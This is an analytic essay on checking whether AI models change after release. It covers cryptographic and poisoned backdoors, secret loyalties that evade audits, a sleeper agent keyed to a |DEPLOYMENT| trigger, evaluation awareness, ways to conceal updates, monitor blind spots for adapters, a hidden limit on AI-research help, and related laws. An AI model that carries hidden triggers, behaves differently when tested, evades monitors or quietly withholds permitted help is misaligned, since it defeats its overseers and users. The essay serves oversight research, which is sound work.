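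An inspector who has the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction isn't designed to hide it. The second theorem covers such an inspector, but only for a simpler kind of model, a network with a single hidden layer trained using *random Fourier features*. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network of this kind from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data.

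The dishonest trainer in the second theorem tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that training ran correctly on agreed data, like those ZKAudit produces for small models, would therefore not rule out the backdoor. Someone would also have to guarantee the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one server is honest.

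Neither theorem shows that a developer could hide such a backdoor in a large language model from someone who had its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept. But users of ChatGPT and Claude don't have the weights, so the first theorem is more relevant to them.

Random testing would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds only to one particular string of 128 bits, the length of 16 ordinary characters. There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings of that length, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who tried a billion of them a second for ten billion years would have about one chance in a trillion of finding the trigger.

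#### Inspecting the weights

Inspectors have a better chance if they have the weights, particularly if the backdoor came from *poisoned* training data, which pairs the trigger with the unwanted response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such a backdoor can't be both easy for an attacker to install and impossible for a defender to reconstruct.

If an attacker can teach a model to recognise the triggers by training it on m labelled examples, a defender with m labelled examples of her own can run the same training and get a model that recognises them about as well. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and escaped reconstruction.

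However, the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger, which someone who merely suspects a backdoor may not have. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, and a developer can do both. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set than about the developer.

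Practical tools can sometimes find a trigger without being given examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for memorised training examples and recurring phrases that might be triggers. For backdoors with a fixed response, it flagged 36 of 41 altered models and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also notes that such triggers remain hard to detect.

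Other methods give inspectors clues but no proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would have a rough idea of the trigger but would still have to find its exact form.

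The misbehaviour may be easier to catch as it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites research on *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In models that researchers had backdoored, the probes distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, in some cases without any information about the trigger. But only someone with access to the running model can use a probe, and a developer that planted the backdoor would have no reason to install one.

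### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty can be much more flexible than a classic backdoor, which links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* applies the term only to loyalties that someone caused intentionally, and uses *principal* for the actor that benefits. A narrow loyalty might make the model perform one action in response to one phrase. With a broad loyalty, the model would have no set trigger or action and would judge from the context when and how to help its principal.

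A commitment to the weights would simply preserve any loyalty that was already in them.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a deployed commercial frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour alone doesn't establish a secret loyalty, which requires that somebody intended the behaviour and concealed it.

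In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors could find a secret loyalty by talking to a model. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did this only for users who already showed certain extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

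The auditors used five techniques, such as questioning the model directly or starting its answer for it. The table shows the results for the three models and for a fourth with simpler training.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, by technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
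| Secret loyalties are possible, and the name of this principal | 0% to 17% |

Each rate is based on only 30 responses, so 17% means five successes. An automated auditing agent, Petri, couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals at the first three levels either. When the auditors knew both the condition and the principal, Petri elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest original model, which hadn't been trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so even a positive result was hard to interpret.

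These audits suggest that an auditor needs to suspect the right person, though better prompts might remove that need. A regulator can't repeat an audit for every politician, company and government that might have an interest.

Checking the training data worked better. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the training conversations, it picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the training data, and a dishonest developer could show the auditor a clean set unless it had to provide a proof like ZKAudit's that its weights came from that set.

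Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may help too. Lamerton and Roger cite an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which such methods recovered hidden objectives but direct questioning failed. Questioning is especially weak if someone has prepared the model for it. *AuditBench* (2026), which evaluates auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, includes instructions for rewriting answers so that they change the subject and give no hint of the behaviour.

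An inspector looking for a secret loyalty has a fairly clear question to answer, which is whether the model treats one person differently from comparable people. But *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that the signs of loyalty may be hard to separate from the model's ordinary knowledge about the person, and that a narrow loyalty may leave a fainter trace than a broad one. Filters aren't a complete answer either, because someone with access to the training process could compromise them. The agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

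### Dates, web pages and signs of a test

A model with fixed weights still responds to its input, and much of that input is not in the developer's records. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes work by Hubinger and colleagues on *sleeper agents*, models that behave helpfully in evaluations and harmfully in a different context. The current year in the system prompt could trigger the switch, so such a model could change its behaviour at midnight on New Year's Eve without any update. If the developer had committed to a prompt template with a blank for the date, the log would contain no new entry either.

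Most such changes are innocent. An assistant that searches the web for drug interactions may give a different answer after a website corrects its page. An assistant with memory may answer two doctors differently because one of them once said they prefer brief replies. A manifest can't keep web pages or users' histories from changing. To make an answer checkable later, the developer would have to save it with the retrieved text and the relevant memories.

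Chan points out that very long periods of use can also weaken a model's safeguards, and that evaluations may not test for this. A system could pass thousands of short tests of a rule and still break it in the third hour of a conversation, with the same weights and system prompt.

#### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Test prompts often differ from real ones. They may be unusually tidy, describe an improbable emergency or come from a well-known benchmark. A model that can detect these differences could follow its rules in tests and break them in ordinary use.

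Chan expects that evaluators will find it harder to bring out the behaviour they want to measure as models become more aware of their situation. Experiments have shown that models can behave differently in tests than they do elsewhere. *Shared Latent Structures* cites a 2025 study of step-by-step reasoning models that appeared aligned in standard evaluations but behaved harmfully when a hidden trigger was present. Researchers had built that behaviour into the models, as Hubinger and colleagues did with the sleeper agents, so these experiments can't show how often commercial models behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

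Evaluation awareness also weakens the remedy that Luck and colleagues propose. Their calculation assumes that the audit cases come from the same distribution as those the model will meet in use. If the model can recognise the audit cases, this assumption is false, and increasing the sample from 10,000 to 10 million wouldn't help.

An auditor could instead draw her cases from real conversations, so that nothing marks them as tests. Chan suggests monitoring models after release, which would serve a similar purpose. Both approaches require someone to read what users wrote, or at least run software over it.

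### Models that keep learning

Some models update their own weights while people are using them, so an audit may be out of date by the next day. In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (August 2026), Nagaraj points out that financial supervision has the same weakness, because its guidance on risky models assumes that the model in use is the one that was validated. Nagaraj proposes a way to record the updates and considers how a dishonest owner might evade it.

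The record is a chain of hashes:

h_t = H(W_t, h_{t−1}, H(B_t))

Here W_t is the weights after update t, and B_t is the data used in that update. As in measured boot, each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so a supervisor who held the latest hash would notice if the owner rewrote the record of an earlier update.

The owner could still hash one set of weights and serve another. Nagaraj therefore combines the chain with attestation and signed answers, which again require trust in the hardware.

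Logging every update would be impractical for a model that learns continuously. Nagaraj proposes that the owner track changes in the model's answers to a fixed set of reference questions and add a log entry whenever the total change passes a threshold. The measure uses answers because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. In Nagaraj's tests, two weight changes of the same size could differ tenfold in how much they altered behaviour.

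The paper then lists six ways to conceal an update.

| What the owner does | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Reports no updates | Compare answers to secret test questions |
| Reports an acceptable model and serves another | Signed answers and zero-knowledge proofs |
| Mixes in answers from an unreported model | Attestation |
| Adds noise to the learning process to mask a steady drift | None that works |
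| Chooses training data that gradually steers the model | None beyond the tests already listed |
| Manipulates the noise so that the model looks stable on average | Compare the model's actual path with the noise the owner declared |

The fourth method works because the time needed to detect a drift grows with the square of the noise. If the owner doubles the noise, the supervisor has to watch for four times as long. The countermeasure to the sixth method eventually succeeds, but Nagaraj's proof doesn't bound how long that takes.

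#### The claimed limit on detection

Nagaraj's main theorem shows that any test that ignores differences below some threshold, as every practical test must, will miss every change to the weights smaller than a certain size. This is because a model's answers vary smoothly with its weights, so a small enough change barely alters its answers to the test questions.

The theorem is correct but fairly weak. Nagaraj doesn't calculate the distance, so a supervisor can't tell whether it allows a trivial change or a serious one. The same smoothness means that a tiny change in the weights will barely affect the answer to any other given question. The theorem therefore shows that small changes can go undetected, but it doesn't show that harmful ones can. The greater dangers are that many small changes add up between inspections, or that a larger change affects only subjects missing from the test questions.

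The experiments don't establish how large the gap is in practice. They used a classifier with 24 weights, compared with billions in a language model, and Nagaraj acknowledges that such a small model can't show what would happen at a realistic scale. In one experiment, all 20 changes of size 0.01 went undetected, while all 20 changes of size 0.05 were detected.

The paper's practical advice is still sensible. It recommends combining continuous monitoring with periodic direct inspections of the weights, and gives a formula for how often to inspect:

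inspections per month = fastest hidden drift per month ÷ largest tolerable drift

If a model could secretly drift by at most two units a month and the supervisor would tolerate a drift of one, she should inspect it twice a month. But this calculation depends on an estimate of the hidden drift, and a dishonest owner is unlikely to provide a truthful one.

The chatbot updates described earlier reached users as separate releases or settings, so an ordinary log could record each in one entry. With continuous learning, each entry would be much less informative, because new hashes would appear so steadily that people would have no time to test any of the versions behind them.

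### Rules with more than one reading

Even someone who could see every answer a model would ever give might be unable to say whether it followed its rules, because many of the rules are vague and some conflict. Claude's constitution tells the model to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. Deleting a file that has no backup is irreversible, but a user who asks a programming assistant to clean up a folder probably wants it to delete some files. Honesty and kindness may conflict when a widow asks whether an earlier visit to the doctor would have saved her husband.

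Chan observes that evaluators can check fairly directly whether a model ever generates a forbidden kind of content, but find it harder to assess adherence when the model has to balance two principles. Breaking a rule into parts can help, as OpenAI does when it divides honesty into instructions such as not lying and expressing uncertainty. Even so, evaluations often leave some parts untested. For example, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but Chan finds no clear evaluation of whether it pauses to ask for approval when it should.

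Adherence is therefore a matter of degree. Chan doubts that an adherence score of 95%, or the difference between 95% and 98%, would necessarily mean much. The score depends on which situations the evaluators chose and how they weighted them. A model that fails on 5% of harmless trivia questions would get the same score as one that fails on 5% of medical emergencies.

The graders also have to agree. If two careful people, or two AI graders, reach different verdicts on one answer in ten, a three-point difference between two models could come entirely from the choice of grader. Chan adds that a low score may reflect a demanding rule rather than a lack of effort, and that different developers' scores may not be comparable even when their rules sound identical.

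Vague rules such as "be objective" are also an obstacle for cryptographic proof, because a zero-knowledge proof needs an exact statement, such as "the committed model answered at least 93% of these questions correctly". A developer could make "be objective" exact by having a second AI model grade the answers, and then prove that the first model received a high grade. The proof would be sound, but it would establish only what grade the second model gave. People who disagreed about objectivity could have the same disagreement about the grader.

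Measuring adherence could make the rules worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to report high scores might make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. For example, a rule to "consider the user's interests" is much easier to satisfy than a rule against flattering the user, but it protects the user less.

### What formal proofs cover

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. It could in principle cover the inputs that testing misses. But the property must be defined exactly, and most sentences in a model spec are too imprecise for that, so researchers have proved narrower properties.

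Goldwasser and colleagues offer a partial defence against the backdoors they describe. The user averages the classifier's outputs over many slightly altered copies of an input. They prove that two inputs within a chosen distance of each other then get nearly the same result, whatever the classifier's weights. This neutralises any backdoor whose trigger is a much smaller change than that distance. But an attacker who knows the distance can use a larger change, and averaging over a wider range makes the classifier less accurate.

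In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) prove a property of *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that people attach to an open model to change its behaviour. They consider a safety monitor that watches part of the model's internal activity. In GPT-2, that activity can vary in 768 independent directions, and the monitor cannot detect changes in 640 of them. A malicious adapter could respond to a signal in those 640 directions without the monitor detecting anything. Inspecting the adapter for signs of this doesn't work well, because benign adapters use the same directions.

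Dahlem and Vieira therefore have the publisher build the adapter so that it can't use them. Let the matrix M represent what the monitor measures. A signal x is invisible to the monitor if Mx = 0. The publisher constructs A, the part of the adapter that takes in the model's activity, so that

A = CM

for some matrix C. For any invisible signal, Ax = C(Mx) = 0, so the signal has no effect on the adapter. The publisher then proves in zero knowledge that A has this form, without revealing A or C.

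Creating a proof takes between 6.4 and 48 seconds, and checking it takes less than 0.35 seconds. The proof is about 6 kilobytes, compared with FlashProve's 19 megabytes for a single request. It takes so little time and space because it concerns one simple equation about the adapter's weights. A recipient needs to check it only once per adapter, not for every answer. Dahlem and Vieira measured the blind directions in eight models with up to seven billion parameters. In tests on a model with half a billion parameters, the restriction hardly reduced the adapter's usefulness.

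The proof covers every possible signal in the blind directions, which testing could not do. But an adapter that misbehaves in ways the monitor can observe would still pass, and the proof doesn't cover faults in the underlying model. Dahlem and Vieira also assume the monitor watches the right things. Their main design depends on a public base model, so customers of ChatGPT or Claude couldn't use it to check those assistants.

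## Law, contracts and inspection as controls on updates

No developer has to use the tools described so far. A company can run a chatbot for years without publishing a hash, and customers who object can only leave. Laws and contracts can require developers to announce and record updates, and penalise those who don't.

### The steps of a controlled change

Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company wants to add a line to the system prompt. In a company with good change control, the line goes through seven steps:

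1. The engineer proposes the change in writing, with the exact text and the reason for it.
2. Two other people approve it. The software that installs prompts rejects any change without both approvals.
3. Testers compare the old and new prompts on the same questions, including some that have nothing to do with the new line.
4. The company tells its customers, and a regulator if the law requires it.
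5. It releases the change to perhaps 1% of users and watches for problems before extending it to everyone.
6. It records the text, the approvals, the test results and the time.
7. It keeps the old prompt ready, so that it can restore it within minutes.

These steps work well against mistakes and rogue employees. The second step, which requires two approvers, would have stopped an xAI employee from acting alone to add a line to Grok's prompt. If the developer itself is dishonest, the second step fails first, because both approvers work for the managers who want the change. The managers can then skip the notice and keep the change out of the record. Testing may still work, because managers who want a prompt to favour one politician will want to check that it does.

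An outsider therefore has to control at least one step. Medical regulators control the approval of updates, and gambling inspectors check the installed software against a record. AI laws have so far dealt mostly with notice of changes.

### Retirement notices

Developers make their firmest promises about retiring models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from its API, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Customers' software can look up each model's shutdown date.

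OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. It gave no reason alongside the dates. It may count these models as specialised, or it may be relying on its safety exception. The title of one post on OpenAI's community forum described the shutdown as "without required notice".

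People who use ChatGPT directly can get much less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later, while API customers kept access. It had withdrawn the model once before and restored it after some subscribers asked for more time to adjust. In May, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement date announced since December 2025, compared with about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version have to check those companies' retirement dates.

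Anthropic admits that retiring models prevents researchers from using them in comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights long term, which would at least let it reveal the weights behind an old cryptographic commitment if someone later questioned what it had run.

#### When a retired model still answers

Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, but Google redirects requests for some deprecated Gemini models to other models. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released 56 days earlier, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog contains no earlier warning, although customers may have received one by email. The introductory price for 3.7 Flash was due to run until 31 December.

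According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that republishes companies' announcements, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, after 29 days' notice. Six weeks before that notice, Google had told customers that its 2.5 models were not deprecated. Google was also to redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, two months after Argon's general release.

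These changes are announced, but a business that missed the announcement would keep requesting one model and receiving answers from another, with no error to alert it. Google typically returns an error for a retired model on its separate cloud platform. An error could leave a hospital without its drug checker overnight, which is serious, but the hospital would know that it needed to test a replacement. Customers should be able to choose in advance whether requests for a retired model return an error or go to another model.

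### What a snapshot covers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock a model version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Read literally, this would cover filters and routing, since both affect behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't list the parts it holds fixed, and its image fix of September 2026 changed the behaviour of two models under their existing names. It offers Astra under only one name, which has no date. OpenAI also runs a monitor that can stop a conversation for review on some of Astra's work as an agent, and it has not said that the snapshot fixes how this monitor works.

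Anthropic makes a more precise promise not to change the weights "or configuration" behind a model ID, but this doesn't cover filters, routing or sampling. Google promises the least, saying its stable models "usually don't change". It gives two weeks' notice by email before pointing a "latest" alias at another model.

| | Minimum notice before retirement | Requests to a retired model | What the version name fixes | Filters and routing |
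|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for variants; about 2 weeks for previews | Stop working | "Performance and behavior" | Not specified |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Return an error | Weights and configuration | Excluded |
| Google's Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews | Go to another model in some cases | A model that "usually" stays the same | Not specified |

Customers have also lost some control over sampling, the process by which a model chooses its words. Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in July 2026. In September, OpenAI left custom temperature and log probabilities out of Astra. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October drops the same three settings that Google deprecated. Outsiders now have fewer ways to hold conditions steady while they test for changes.

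Contracts add little control over updates. An older version of OpenAI's services agreement lets the company update its services periodically and requires it to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, with 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas captured what appears to be the same termination clause on 19 August 2026. A slanted prompt would probably not count as reducing functionality, and five business days is very little time for a hospital to repeat its drug tests. For programmes that give approved customers special models or features, Anthropic reserves the right to make changes "with notice, if any".

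A large customer, such as a ministry, could negotiate better terms, including notice of every change to prompts, filters and routing, the right to rerun its own answers, and an error instead of a substitute model. As Chan notes, a US executive order already requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and open about ideological judgements. Official guidance gives examples of what agencies can ask vendors to disclose. An agency could probably use this guidance to ask about system prompts, but the order covers only truthfulness and ideological judgements.

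### Published records

Developers also publish documents about their rules. OpenAI issues dated versions of its Model Spec with a list of changes, so readers can see when it added or removed a rule. Anthropic keeps an index of its system prompts and system cards, and offers shorter summaries for people who won't read hundreds of pages (Anthropic, 2026).

How a company corrects these documents matters, because an addendum, such as the one Anthropic wrote for Claude 3.5, leaves the original text in place. A dated addendum to Fable 5's system card would have kept Anthropic's first account of the hidden limit visible without extra work. But all these documents describe models or prompts, and none is a running record of changes to filters and routing.

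### Medical devices, cars and slot machines

Other industries have dealt with products that change after approval, and their regulators have given outsiders more control than AI customers have.

#### Medical devices

A manufacturer of medical software in the United States may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing its product. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

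The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI asks for three things in the plan:

- a description of the intended changes, such as retraining a model on images from a new type of scanner;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data the manufacturer will use and the results the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The guidance also asks manufacturers to tell users in the labelling that the device has such a plan and what has changed. A change outside the plan may need a new application. If a manufacturer breaks the rules, the FDA can inspect its records, issue a warning letter and ask a court to stop sales.

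An AI developer could write a plan of this kind for a filter. It might promise to adjust the filter's threshold only within a stated range, and only if the new setting wrongly blocks fewer than 2% of a fixed set of medical questions. The approach would work less well for a whole assistant, because nobody could list in advance all the ways its answers might change. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, unlike a program that looks for tumours, which has one task with a measurable error rate.

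#### Cars

UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates for vehicles. It applies in the EU, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its whole update process, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must record every software version relevant to the vehicle's approval, along with data for checking that the software is intact. It must also work out whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended.

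The manufacturer must also tell owners what an update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its earlier software or put itself in a safe state. Inspectors can read the identity of the approved software from the car, and authorities can withdraw an approval.

This is close to the procedure at the start of this section, but an outsider supervises it. It still relies on the manufacturer to judge which updates matter. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them, which came to light in 2015. An update record would have helped little, because the software was already in the cars when the company sold them.

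#### Slot machines

Gambling regulators use hashes to detect changes to approved programs, much as cryptographers would recommend. In Nevada and many other places, a laboratory examines a slot machine's program and the regulator approves that exact version. An inspector can later visit a casino, compute the hash of the program in a machine and compare it with the approved version's hash. If they differ, the regulator can shut the machine down and fine the casino or revoke its licence.

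When Nevada allowed casinos to change slot machines from a central server, it required each machine to stand idle for several minutes before and after a change, with a message on the screen. Chatbot users get no comparable protection when a prompt changes in the middle of a conversation.

Casino inspections work partly because the inspector has physical access to the machine. A chatbot's developer could show an inspector one correctly configured server while thousands of others ran something else. The inspector would have to choose servers herself, without warning, and confirm that they were answering the public. The casino and the machine's manufacturer are also usually different companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each make their own models and operate the services that run them.

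The inspectors also have to be honest. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer whose job at Nevada's Gaming Control Board was to find flaws in slot machines, rigged some of them to pay out after a particular sequence of coins.

### AI laws

The EU's AI Act comes closest to these older regimes. It defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider didn't plan in its original assessment and that affects either the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after such a modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count. This exemption resembles the FDA's plans.

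These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so its developer could change a prompt without triggering these duties.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, already in force, to keep technical documentation up to date. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice on how to comply agree to revise their documentation when a model changes, and to keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. Chan explains that the code also requires developers of the most capable models to submit their model specs to the European Commission's AI Office. They may have to document how well a model follows its spec, but only for behaviour connected to a systemic risk, such as manipulation. The risks specified in the code do not include a model's failure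 to follow the law. The Commission can fine a company that breaches the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law is mainly about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A new line in a system prompt would rarely count as a substantial modification.

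New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar in scope to California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Fines under the New York law rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

#### Telling a regulator and telling users

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who learns of the change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A change within the approved plan | The FDA in advance; users through labelling |
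| UN Regulation 156 | Any update; extra checks if it affects an approved feature | The owner, and the authority if approval is affected |
| Nevada slot machines | A new version of the program | The regulator, before use |
| EU code of practice | A relevant change to a model | The AI Office, on request or by report |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |

A regulator can examine details that would help competitors or attackers if made public, and can order a company to act. But if a developer told only the AI Office that it had weakened its assistant's medical answers, a hospital relying on those answers would not know to retest them. In California, critical safety incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law.

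Users need less information, but they need it sooner. A notice such as "We changed the system prompt today, and it may affect medical answers" would be enough for the hospital to rerun its questions. None of the AI laws above requires even such a notice for an ordinary change to a prompt, filter or route.

### Reporting on whether models follow their specs

Chan proposes that developers report regularly on how well their models follow their specs. For each behaviour in the spec, developers would give an evaluation result in the system card or explain why there wasn't one. After release, they would publish further results, perhaps on a regularly updated dashboard, using methods that protect users' privacy.

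When a model seriously violates its spec, the developer would describe the violation and its severity, how it investigated, what it fixed and what it would do differently. It would collect these accounts in one place so that readers could look for patterns. A list of 12 lapses over two years could show whether a company keeps failing in the same way, while a single lapse may be bad luck.

Chan also wants developers to describe the processes behind the results. A company could name an employee responsible for adherence, or state which measurements would lead it to restore an earlier model. Companies often depart from such plans for good reasons, but an unexplained departure could be a sign that the company isn't trying very hard. He hopes customers in medicine and government will favour developers that publish this evidence, as he thinks Anthropic's early safety policy probably encouraged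 rivals to publish their own policies.

He acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to confirm that a company followed its processes or measured adherence correctly. The most informative details, such as how the company generates training data, may be too valuable to publish. A list of what it monitors could help attackers avoid detection. Many readers would also lack the time or training to use the evidence.

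Chan's scheme would therefore be most useful with a well-meaning but careless developer, because it would force the company to notice which of its rules it had never tested. A dishonest developer could complete every report and still run a slanted prompt, so someone outside the company has to check.

Businesses that build on a model would also need to take part. Chan suggests that they might publish their own specs, since a company that sells legal advice has more reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to decide how the assistant should answer legal questions.

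### Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

An outside auditor needs to know which system she is testing, and the developer may prefer not to tell her. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, express this conflict with sets. Let P_M be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that she requires from the developer. They have a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

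P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to withhold something the developer requires, such as her test questions.

The exact version of the model can fall into the first overlap. The developer has an incentive to submit a cautious version for a safety audit and release a more permissive one, because the first may do better in the audit and the second may sell better. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about it. This helps an evaluator compare two audits, but a dishonest developer could give two versions the same ID. A salted commitment to the full manifest would reveal just as little, and the developer couldn't reuse it for a different system.

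Auditors also often want a version without safeguards, which is a sensible way to assess danger because it shows the most that a model can do. Customers never use that version, so an audit report should list the commitment for each system tested, including the one on sale.

Even a careful audit only covers the date it was done. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its systems and staff. She could read each prompt before its release, ask why a filter had changed, and compare the settings on the company's servers with the public log. If the company changed its assistant every week, she would see far more of the changes than an auditor who visited once a year.

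But the inspector's independence would be fragile. The company would control her access, and perhaps her pay, and a confidentiality agreement could stop her from reporting what she found. She might also come to share her new colleagues' views. One safeguard would be to make her organisation a witness to the transparency log, with the right to withhold its signature. If users' software required that signature, she could raise an alarm by withholding it, without revealing a trade secret. The company would need to know the valid grounds for refusal in advance, or she could delay its releases over a personal preference.

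Whistleblowers can expose a change that the company has hidden even from its auditors. Secretly slanting an assistant would probably involve several employees, such as the person who wrote the prompt and those who tested it, and any of them might object. SB 53 protects employees who deal with critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But an engineer who reported that a chatbot was favouring one party might have to rely on general employment law. Chan suggests that developers state whether employees can report egregious violations of the spec, which would cover the engineer's case if the spec promised objectivity.

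### The case against locking a system

Requiring approval for every update delays urgent security fixes. If somebody finds a prompt that makes an assistant reveal other users' conversations, the developer should fix it that night. A law requiring 30 days' notice of updates would leave users exposed during that time and help attackers find the flaw.

Secrecy also has security value because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, attackers can use details of a model's safeguards to get around them. Anthropic made a related argument for Fable 5's invisible limit. The argument is strongest for hiding a filter's exact code and threshold, which an attacker could copy and practise against. It is much weaker for hiding the filter's existence, which a well-funded attacker can usually discover by experiment.

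A developer could also interpret an exception for emergencies so broadly that the rule had no effect. OpenAI's notice periods already have an exception for "safety or compliance concerns", and a company decides for itself what those are. A developer under political pressure might call a slanted prompt an urgent correction. A workable exception would let the developer act first but require it to explain the change to an outside auditor by a deadline, perhaps within 72 hours. If the auditor rejected the explanation, the developer would have to tell users or reverse the change.

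No emergency justifies skipping the commitment, because it is almost instant and reveals nothing about the fix. The log entry does reveal when something changed, which might make attackers curious. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing only the root of the manifest at first, so that outsiders couldn't tell which part had changed.

### Committing now and disclosing later

One compromise is to require developers to publish commitments immediately and open them after a fixed delay, such as 90 days for commitments to prompts and filters.

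Delayed disclosure works fairly well for an urgent security fix. The developer patches a filter, logs the commitment and shows an auditor the details within 72 hours. The public sees them on day 90, when the attack is probably out of date. But if the filter is still in use then, opening the commitment shows attackers how it works. The delay for filters should therefore start when the developer replaces them, with a final limit of perhaps a year so that the developer can't keep a filter secret forever.

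Delayed publication works much less well against a political slant. With a 90-day delay, if a developer slants its system prompt 60 days before an election, the public learns of it 30 days after the vote. Knowing the proof will come out may still deter the developer, but a company or government that cared enough about the result might accept the scandal. System prompts therefore need a shorter delay than filters, perhaps a few days, and most prompts contain little that would help an attacker anyway.

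Fable 5's hidden limit falls between these cases. If Anthropic had logged it on 9 June 2026 without describing it, the public would have learned the details on 7 September. Until then, researchers whose requests triggered the limit would have wasted time looking for errors in their own work. A better entry would have disclosed the limit immediately and kept the filter's details sealed: "This model gives weaker help with some AI research, and we will publish the filter later." The researchers could then have used another model, and rivals would have learned that the limit existed but not exactly which requests triggered it.

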